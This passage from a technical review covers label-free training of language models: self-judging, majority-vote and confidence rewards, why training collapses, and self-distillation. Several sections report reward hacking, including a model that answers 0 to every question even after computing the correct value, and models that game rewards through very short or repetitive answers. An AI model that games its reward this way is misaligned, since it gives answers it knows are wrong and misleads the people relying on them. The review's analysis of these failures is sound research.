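| Two rounds with its own verdicts (best setting) | 43.3% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with correct verdicts | 53.2% |

The last two runs started their second round from the same model. Using the model's own verdicts then raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while using correct verdicts raised it by 12.5, so the model could still learn much more from these puzzles than it did from its own judgement. A third self-judged round brought accuracy to 44.1% at best, and arranging the puzzles from easy to hard brought it to 44.8%.

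Shared blind spots may not explain all of the shortfall. Some verdicts were wrong by chance, and requiring more agreement between repeated verdicts made the ones that were kept more accurate. But requiring stricter agreement in the second round did not improve the policy. The remaining errors may have been systematic, or the stricter rule may have discarded too many useful examples. Qi and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations.

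Their larger model is the best evidence against the objection. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 criticised and revised its solutions over several turns, training on the results raised its accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% when it was trained with correct verdicts. The 4-billion-parameter model reached only 42.2% with this kind of feedback, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained less than a point from simple self-judging. So a capable enough model can catch most of the mistakes that matter for its training, at least on tasks like this one. The puzzles are a favourable case, because a solver can check a proposed solution one statement at a time. On more varied reasoning problems, gains from self-judging were modest, and some scores fell.

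A separate judge does not always do better than a model judging itself, because its blind spots are different but not necessarily fewer. In experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, an outside judge with 13 billion parameters improved on self-judging, but one with 6 billion was only about as good. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters did worse than the model's own judgements in the first round, at 24.6% against 27.9%, perhaps because it favoured long answers.

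A model that judges its own answers can miss that a fact has changed, and judging more carefully may not fix this. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then trained them on a new version with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question directly, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old one and the new one. Such a model would approve outdated answers in its own training data, and without outside information it could not tell which version is current.

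## Can agreement among a model's own answers replace a reward?

Training can reward an answer because the model often reaches the same result, or because the model's probabilities showed high confidence as it wrote. Researchers call these intrinsic rewards. They are calculated only from the model's outputs and probabilities, so they need no labels, reward model or judging prompt. The model doesn't have to read and grade each answer, as it does when it judges its own answers.

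### Counting votes and measuring confidence

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe majority-vote training as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of problems and sample several answers to each from the current model.
2. Extract the final result from every answer and find the most common one.
3. Give an answer a reward of 1 if its result matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
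4. Make one reinforcement-learning update with these rewards, then repeat with the updated model.

Suppose the model works out 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408 four times, 398 twice, and 418 and 428 once each. The most common result, 408, becomes a pseudo-label. The four answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, whatever their reasoning. The pseudo-label can change whenever the model does. Voting needs results that a program can compare, which is easy for numbers but hard for the ice prompt, where two good explanations may not share a sentence.

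Confidence rewards are calculated from a single answer. The table shows four that *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared with majority voting. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

| Reward | How to compute it for an answer |
|---|---|
| Probability | Multiply the probabilities of all its tokens |
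| Trajectory-level entropy | Average the log-probabilities of its tokens |
| Token-level entropy | Average the entropy at each token and put a minus sign in front |
| Self-certainty | Average the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution |

All of these rewards rest on the assumption that results which are frequent or confident are more likely to be right.

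### Where repeated voting leads

He and colleagues derived what majority voting does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the current model's answer ends in the majority result. An update maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. As in the first section, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. The reward r is 1 for answers with the majority result and 0 for the rest, so the factor is e^(1/β) for the former and 1 for the latter. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p. Dividing by this total gives the new probability of the majority result:

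p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority result by the same number. So p approaches 1 from any starting value above zero, as long as the majority stays the same. In the limit, the model gives only answers that end in the original majority result, and their relative probabilities are the same as at the start.

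Suppose e^(1/β) = 3 and the model's most common answer has a probability of 40% on each of two problems. The first is 17 × 24, for which the most common answer, 408, is right. The second is a well-known puzzle: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? The most common answer is 10 cents, which is wrong, and the model gives the right answer, 5 cents, 35% of the time.

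| Updates | Probability of the majority result | Accuracy on 17 × 24 | Accuracy on the bat and ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 19% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 3% |

The reward rises in exactly the same way on both problems. This is the same sharpening as in the last section, and here it raises average accuracy over the two problems from 37.5% to 49%. Further updates bring it close to 50%, the share of problems on which the first vote was right. In general, sharpening brings the accuracy of single answers to that of a vote taken before training. This usually helps, because votes tend to be more accurate than single answers, but under the formula accuracy can't rise above that of the vote.

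Real updates move only part of the way from p to p′. He and colleagues checked the prediction on four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 answers per update. On each problem, the most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples and had more than 98% after 50 updates, and no other answer ever overtook it. They argue less formally that most confidence rewards have the same effect.

Whether the policy approaches certainty also depends on the reference model used in the KL penalty. In the derivation, each update measures divergence from the current model, so the reference changes with the policy. If the reference were fixed at the original model, the best policy in the example would stay at 67%. The standard setup in the experiments had no KL penalty.

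### Early gains and a later fall

He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run based its reward on majority votes among the model's own answers, and another used reference answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat the other, but later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers for five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every setting ended in a decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, about four passes through the data.

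Shafayat and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics on the DAPO training set. Accuracy on held-out problems rose at about the same rate as with true answers, peaked between steps 400 and 600 at roughly twice its initial level, and then dropped, while training with true answers continued to improve the model. When accuracy dropped, the voting reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. On two other training sets, voting matched the best results from training with true answers.

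Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this behavior when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on science questions, using majority votes as the reward. By step 846, the model answered 0 to every question. On a question about a sugar solution, it worked out the correct value, 68.4 grams, but still gave 0 as its final answer. Because all its sampled answers agreed, each received the full reward.

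Sharpening alone can't explain this. It would move the answers to each problem towards their original majority answer, so accuracy would level off near that of the first vote, and different problems would keep different answers. A model that replaces 68.4 grams with 0 has changed its majority answer, which the derivation assumes stays fixed. Something else must be making the answers to different problems converge.

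The reward affects how the model fails. He and colleagues distinguish three patterns:

- Gradual degradation. Majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest and did not collapse within one pass through the data.
- Length collapse. The probability reward led to very short answers, because every additional token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. With a probability of 0.9 per token, an answer of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.12.
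- Repetition collapse. Both entropy rewards are averages over tokens, and repeated text is easy to predict. The model could raise the average by padding its answers with repetition.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make voting harder to game by rewarding agreement inside the reasoning. At each intermediate step, they measured which of the sampled final results the model assigned the highest probability. An answer received a higher reward if its steps favored its own result early and consistently, and a bonus encouraged variety. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH problems, compared with 51.8% after training with true answers. This reward was not among the five whose collapse He and colleagues documented.

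### Which models can learn from their own votes?

In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting raised performance only for a Qwen model that had received extra mathematical pretraining, which improved in both mathematics and science. The model that ended up answering 0 had improved for a while before collapsing after about 500 steps. A Llama model got worse even as its reward rose. Training with self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting, in one case after about 200 steps, so its relatively good results with Qwen3 may not extend to other models.

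The Llama result changed when the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter base version on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions. Majority voting improved this model considerably. Training on the same problems with the reasoning removed from the solutions did not have this effect. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so the later label-free stage depended on an earlier stage that used checked answers.

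He and colleagues measured these differences between models with the model collapse step, the number of updates before reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of voting rewards that match the rewards from true answers. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later under majority voting also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative based on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

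With settings chosen to hasten collapse, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 updates. Measuring this took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with true answers. The measure looks useful for rejecting poor candidates, but three models collapsed by update 22 and the other four lasted beyond update 110, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between these two groups. Computing reward accuracy as He et al. define it also requires true answers, although they say the measure does not. A team without labels would therefore need another sign of collapse, such as a jump in the voting reward.

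### Small training sets don't collapse

Stability depended heavily on the number of training problems. He et al. trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the voting reward rose while true accuracy fell. The pattern was the same across three random seeds for each of the smaller subset sizes.

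This makes voting fairly safe for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled problems it has to solve. Training on 40 competition problems improved accuracy on those problems and on a separate set, and accuracy did not fall later. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with so few problems, the model's answers soon agree completely, so they all get the same reward and the updates stop.

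He and colleagues attribute the stability to how little the model changes. After 600 updates, the KL divergence was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But the model saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32 and about 38 times in the set of 512, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the variety of problems from the effect of how often each was repeated.

They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. Before and after training, they checked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In 22 runs, whether the answer was right did not change, and the model became more certain of its answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The reward mostly strengthened the model's existing preferences on the problem being trained.

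Even when training rewarded wrong answers, the model could still improve on other problems. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-rewarded answer was usually wrong and trained on each separately. Each time, the model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. This test was favourable because those were also the two problems that direct training had corrected. In a broader test, the researchers trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen.

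### How can wrong votes train a model well?

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) starts from a similar puzzle. Zuo and colleagues had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own majority votes, which raised its majority-vote accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. Even its single answers became more accurate than the original votes. Under the sharpening formula this could not happen, because the formula treats each problem separately.

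In practice, an update adds up the gradients (the weight changes computed from each problem's rewards) across a batch of problems and applies the total to one set of weights. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's answers to a problem came from that problem's own gradient, and found that it was less than 1% with 64 to 128 problems in a batch. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on the model's answers to its own problem, and matters only if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong votes.

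Suppose a batch has 256 problems, and the gradient from each true answer has length 1, with a component of 0.15 in a direction common to all of them. These components add up to about 38. If 76 votes are wrong, and their errors also have length 1 but point in unrelated directions, the errors add up to only about √76, or 8.7. With four times as many problems and wrong votes, the common component grows to about 154 and the error to only 17. But if the errors also shared a common component of 0.15, it would grow as fast as the useful signal, and a larger batch would not reduce its share of the total.

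In five Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the errors from majority votes were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. After a correction for sampling noise, the average update from votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An agreement of 1 means the two average updates point in the same direction, and estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

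| Reward | Wrong rewards | Agreement with true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.902 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. It made as many errors as random flipping, but its errors all favoured short answers over long ones and ruined the update. Learned reward models and self-certainty favour certain kinds of answers on every problem. Their errors share a direction about as strongly as the length rule's, but those errors changed the direction of the update much less.

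Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using majority votes in place of true answers. After 20 steps, its majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 difficult held-out problems where it had been wrong, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce. Across all 500 MATH problems, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when the model was trained on votes, but to 84.5% when it was trained on true answers. Doubling the batch size did not close this gap, so errors that cancel within a batch can't fully explain it.

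Cancellation also can't explain why training on a single wrong problem helped with others, because a batch of one has nothing to cancel. Some of the gain may have little to do with correct votes. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and they trained only a Qwen model.

### How coupling between problems can cause collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes collapse to the same sharing of weights. Some weights affect mainly one problem, while others push all answers the same way, for example towards a favourite number. A weight that matters for only one of N problems receives about 1/N of the training signal, whereas a shared weight receives the signal from every problem.

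Ding studies a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i belongs to that problem, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects the answers. With votes among three samples, a problem pushes towards its favoured answer with a force of p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of that answer.

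Suppose a model answers + with a probability of 62% on half the problems and − with the same probability on the other half. The two halves' pushes on v cancel. Now suppose chance shifts v slightly towards +, so that these probabilities become 65% and 59%. The first half then pushes v towards + with a force of 0.068, while the second pushes it towards − with a force of 0.044, so v moves further towards + and the difference grows. This feedback lasts only while the probability of the more likely answer to each problem is below about 79%. Above that, a problem's push weakens as the probability rises, and a shared shift dies out.

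Collapse is therefore a race between each problem becoming certain of its own answer and the shared shift growing large enough to overturn it. With more problems, each one takes longer to become certain, while the shared shift grows at the same rate as before. Collapse sets in above a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving λ makes the critical number about four times as large.

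In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near 80%, the accuracy of the first vote. Above it, every problem ended up with the same answer, so the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to 50%. Nobody has measured λ in a language model, so the resemblance to the threshold between 128 and 512 in those models is a coincidence of the values chosen for the simulations.

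Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare sums of digits. A version with no weight that could push all answers the same way never collapsed. Adding such a weight back made the collapse return, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this setting. Ding also tried to predict individual collapses from measurements taken after brief training with true labels, before the label-free stage began. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for keeping + and − equally common prevented uniform answers, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that used both.

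### Can both explanations be right?

When a model is trained on the majority vote among its own answers, the errors from many wrong votes can nearly cancel out in each update, leaving a small error that they share. This error makes little difference over a few updates. Over hundreds, it can grow, because the votes change with the model and reinforce whatever it has drifted towards.

Wilson and colleagues found a hint of such a remainder. From step 3 to step 11, the errors of different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the useful signal. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. But their 20 updates of 256 problems each covered only about 5,000 problems. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems when it began to decline, and the most stable run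 by He and colleagues lasted for more than 60,000. So most of the evidence that the errors are harmless comes from before the stage at which other models collapsed. If the combined explanation is right, the errors should begin to share a direction before accuracy falls. Measuring them throughout a run that ends in collapse would test this directly.

The two accounts conflict over which training problems to use. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems and expect trouble when a model keeps repeating the same ones. Ding expects more problems to make collapse more likely. The experiments on dataset size favour Ding, since training on 32 problems 600 times each did not cause collapse, while training on thousands of problems once or twice each did.

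Ding's account also fits two remedies that Shafayat and colleagues had tried earlier. They trained on the third of DAPO problems where the model's answers agreed most, so it was already fairly certain, and accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data. In another run, they took all the votes from the original model, so the labels stayed fixed as the model changed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary voting. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the labels were fixed wrong answers, each the model's own most common mistake. Labels that change with the model may therefore be more harmful than fixed labels that are wrong. However, Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model provided far less of the update that true answers would give, even though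 they were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model.

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set they tried, so correct answers to a held-out 1% of the training problems, about 170, were enough to find a good stopping point.

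## Can a model improve by training on its own outputs?

A majority vote or a confidence reward gives a whole answer one score, which all its tokens share. Self-distillation instead gives the model a target for every token. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate a separate and usually stronger teacher, whereas in self-distillation the teacher is a copy of the student with an advantage, such as different sampling settings or extra text in its prompt. The student learns to match the copy's outputs without that advantage.

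Five methods cover the range of help that a teacher copy can get. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) change only the sampling settings. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the teacher a solution with the same result as most of the model's own attempts, a method called U-OPSD. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, describe *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), in which the model revises its first attempt after a pass/fail signal. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) can use error messages, and On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) uses reference solutions.

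| What the teacher copy gets | Method | What each training problem needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra, only other sampling settings | Simple Self-Distillation | The problem |
| One of the model's own solutions, ending in the majority answer | U-OPSD | The problem |
| A first attempt and whether it passed | Self-Distillation Zero | The problem and a way to check answers |
| Error messages and, if there is one, a successful attempt | SDPO | The problem and a checker, such as a test suite |
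| A reference solution | OPSD | The problem and a worked solution |

Only Simple Self-Distillation and U-OPSD need no labels. Any improvement they bring has to come from knowledge the model already has.

### A target for every token

U-OPSD, SDPO and OPSD all let the student write an answer y to a prompt x. The teacher, which also has the extra context c, writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer it computes probabilities for the next token, and training lowers the average difference

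(1/N) Σᵢ D(teacher(· | x, c, y before i), student(· | x, y before i)),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer and D is a measure of difference between two distributions, such as the KL divergence.

Suppose the student has written "Ice floats because it is" and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student | Teacher with a reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| less | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| cold | 0.5 | 0.1 |
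| light | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The KL divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1), or about 0.39. A training step makes "less" more likely and "cold" less likely, and leaves the probability of "light" roughly unchanged. A reward for the finished answer could not show that this was the word to change.

But the teacher has to continue from whatever the student wrote. If the student began "Ice floats because cold things", even a teacher with the reference solution would probably predict "rise" next, so the training step would do little to correct the mistake.

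### Training on unchecked samples

Simple Self-Distillation uses ordinary next-token training and gives the model no extra context. Zhang, Bai and colleagues sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then trained the model on those solutions. They removed empty responses and single-line stubs but never ran the code, so wrong programs stayed in the data.

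The method depends on unusual sampling settings. Training a model on very many of its own ordinary samples doesn't change it on average, because it already fits them as well as any model can. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers used a temperature of 1.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8. A temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-k then keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of those whose probabilities add up to at least p.

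They tested six models on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems. The table shows pass@1 (the accuracy of single answers) and pass@5.

| Model | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@5 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% → 16.2% | 23.0% → 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
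| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |

In the four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more than pass@1. Sharpening, which makes a model's answers more alike, would tend to do the opposite.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens lead to different workable solutions. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model keep choosing the same branch at each fork, while a high temperature adds variety at forks but also errors at locks. The table applies the settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct to an invented example of each.

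| Position | Original probabilities | After temperature 1.6 and top-p 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 98% for the right token, 0.2% for each of ten wrong ones | 100% for the right token |
| Fork | 40%, 33% and 25% for three good tokens, 0.2% for each of ten bad ones | 38%, 34% and 28% for the good tokens |

The same rule removes the bad tokens in both places and keeps all three branches at the fork. After training on such samples, the model can use a higher temperature to try more approaches with less risk of breaking its code. In a small simulation with one fork and three locks on every successful path, the best achievable success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that produced it rose from about 0.6 to 2.1.

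Tuning the temperature of the original model recovered very little of the gain. Across the temperatures the researchers tried, pass@1 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the trained model was still 11.8 points ahead of the best setting. They also prove that any fixed combination of temperature, top-k and top-p can only remove the lowest-ranked tokens and apply the same exponent to the probabilities of the rest. Such a combination can treat locks and forks differently only through the probabilities the model already has.

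The gain doesn't seem to come mainly from correct programs in the training data. In a stress test, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without top-k or top-p. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and some drifted into gibberish in several languages. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 to 48.1%. That score was the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, chosen using the test results themselves, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model.

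The stress test also raises a problem for the explanation. According to the researchers' analysis, a model that fitted untruncated samples perfectly would behave like the original at a higher temperature, but tuning the temperature had gained only 1.1 points. Some of the improvement presumably comes from ways the trained model departs from a perfect fit.

Training only on programming data made the smaller models worse at some other tasks. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 55.0% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 4.7% to 0.3% for the Llama model. The Llama model often answered with a block of code instead of a number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on shell scripting also fell, from 47.5% to 31.7%. Both 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their original scores on most of the other tests.

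### Using a majority answer as the hint

U-OPSD uses the majority vote from the last section to choose context for a teacher. The model attempts each problem eight times. If at least half the attempts reach the same answer, the longest of those attempts goes into the teacher's prompt, and the student trains on the attempts that reached a different answer. The student doesn't train on problems that have no majority or on which all completed attempts agree.

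If the model works out 17 × 24 eight times and answers 408 five times, the teacher is given a worked solution ending in 408. The teacher then computes next-token probabilities at each point in the three failed attempts, including the steps where they went wrong.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared U-OPSD with three label-free rewards and with three methods that use reference answers or solutions, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with checked answers. Qwen3 models can answer directly or, in thinking mode, write out long reasoning first. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

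| Training | Reference answers or solutions | Direct answers | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.6% | 76.1% |
| Majority-vote reward | No | 43.5% | 77.0% |
| Entropy reward | No | 43.0% | 77.2% |
| Self-certainty reward | No | 43.5% | 76.6% |
| U-OPSD | No | 54.3% | 78.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 43.4% | 76.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 45.4% | 76.9% |
| OPSD | Yes | 52.0% | 78.0% |

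For direct answers, U-OPSD gained far more than any of the label-free rewards and slightly more than OPSD with reference solutions. In thinking mode, all the methods scored within two points of the original model.

The runs with label-free rewards may have been too short to reach their best results. They had the same sampling budget as U-OPSD, which ran for 150 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote run on DAPO peaked between steps 400 and 600. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a checkpoint every 25 steps and reported the best one, so they used the test answers to decide when to stop. They have not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds.

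In a check on 64 training problems, 86.7% of the majority answers were right. But the teacher's prompt had to include the reasoning as well as the answer. When it included only the majority answer, the 8-billion-parameter model was less accurate after training than before.

### Does the teacher use what it gets?

If self-distillation passes on the content of a hint, a useless hint should give a worse result. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with OPSD in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*. They gave the teacher the problem's reference solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. They ran the teacher in both thinking mode and direct mode, because the original OPSD experiments had paired a thinking teacher with a student that answered directly. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems when it answered directly,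 over four random seeds. Its accuracy before training was 19.3%.

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Thinking teacher | Direct teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| One for a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Giving the teacher the right solution brought no clear benefit. A solution to a different problem worked about as well, and with a thinking teacher, leaving the solution out raised accuracy by another 11.5 points. Using a thinking teacher instead of a direct one raised accuracy by 14 to 24 points, whatever the teacher's prompt contained. Students of a thinking teacher learned to think at length in a mode meant for direct answers. Their responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and up to 70% of them contained a stray marker that normally closes a block of thinking. Switching thinking mode on would have produced the same behaviour without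 training, and it brought the untrained model to 63.1% accuracy.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three Qwen3 models to answer directly, using a teacher in thinking mode, and then tested them in thinking mode. Average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when training used reference solutions and to 55.4% when it did not. When teacher and student both used thinking mode during training, accuracy fell to 50.7%.

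In another experiment, Li, Xue and colleagues gave the teacher only a final answer, which in some runs was deliberately wrong. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which started at 63.5%, fell to between 57% and 59% either way. These look like single runs, so wrong answers could have beaten correct ones by chance. But the smaller model's gain clearly didn't depend on the answers being correct. The researchers conclude that any change to the teacher's prompt shifts its probabilities, and that the shift sometimes happens to help.

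These results also raise doubts about the large gain from U-OPSD in direct mode. Li, Wang and colleagues found that OPSD with a direct teacher raised Qwen3-8B from 27.5% to 41.7% on AIME 2024. Adhinarta and colleagues measured 26.9% before training and 26.8% after it with a direct teacher, but 45.1% with a thinking teacher. Li, Xue and colleagues also found no gain, with the average across three model sizes going from 15.8% to 15.2%. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict. Until it is resolved, the comparison with OPSD is weak evidence that a majority answer can replace a reference solution.

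Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would most increase accuracy on unseen mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity on a scale from −1 to 1 was 0.12 for GRPO with direct answers and about −0.16 for every version of OPSD. This measure is of limited use for predicting later gains, because OPSD with a thinking teacher later improved direct answers far more than GRPO did.

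### Gains on familiar problems

SDPO's reported gains in programming were measured on the same problems it was trained on. The original experiment removed half of each problem's test cases during training and restored them for evaluation. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half the problems in LiveCodeBench v6 and tested on the other half. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps with four random seeds.

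| Model | SDPO, training problems with new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 points | −2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 points | −0.5 points | +4.9 points |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 points | −9.9 points | +2.6 points |

Models trained with SDPO learned to solve the training problems, and their programs usually passed unseen test cases, but the skill didn't carry over to other problems. Among eight programs written for the same training problem, fewer differed in structure after SDPO than after GRPO, as one would expect if the SDPO-trained model had memorised particular solutions.

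Science questions gave a similar result. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B answered 77.7% of held-out chemistry questions correctly with SDPO and 68.9% with GRPO. Its average accuracy in biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO and rose by 1.6 with GRPO.

The evidence on whether OPSD reduces diversity is mixed. In the runs by Li, Xue and colleagues where teacher and student both answered directly, average accuracy fell by 0.6 points and pass@8 fell by 3.6, so the models could solve fewer problems even with eight attempts. In thinking mode, accuracy fell by 2.8 points and pass@8 by only 1.1. Simple Self-Distillation increased pass@5, which suggests that self-distillation reduces diversity only with some methods and settings.

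### Learning to sound certain

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, propose that correct hints can do harm because a model with the solution in its prompt expresses less uncertainty. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" per answer and was right 30% of the time. With full solutions in its prompt, it used an average of 8.8 such words and was right 98% of the time, and its answers were a seventh as long.

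The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its own answers of each kind. All 1,600 answers were correct.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Answers written without help | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Answers written with the solution in the prompt | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Training on the second kind of answer teaches the model to go straight to a conclusion, as if it had a solution to follow. But it has no solution to follow at test time, and it no longer checks its steps for mistakes. This is a serious problem for any method that selects training data by correctness alone.

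The two sets of answers also differ greatly in length, so the table can't show that the missing doubts caused the harm. Two further experiments suggest that they did. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), training on 800 reasoning traces without expressions of uncertainty lowered the AIME 2024 score of a DeepSeek model of the same size from 50% to 30%. Kim and colleagues also added a penalty for ten words that express uncertainty to ordinary GRPO, and the model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than with SDPO.

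The variety of the training problems mattered too. When trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on them, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it scored lower than GRPO even on the training problems. Kim and colleagues suggest that hesitation is mostly unnecessary on familiar tasks but needed for new ones. This fits the chemistry results, because the training and test questions in that dataset came from the same set of just six types.

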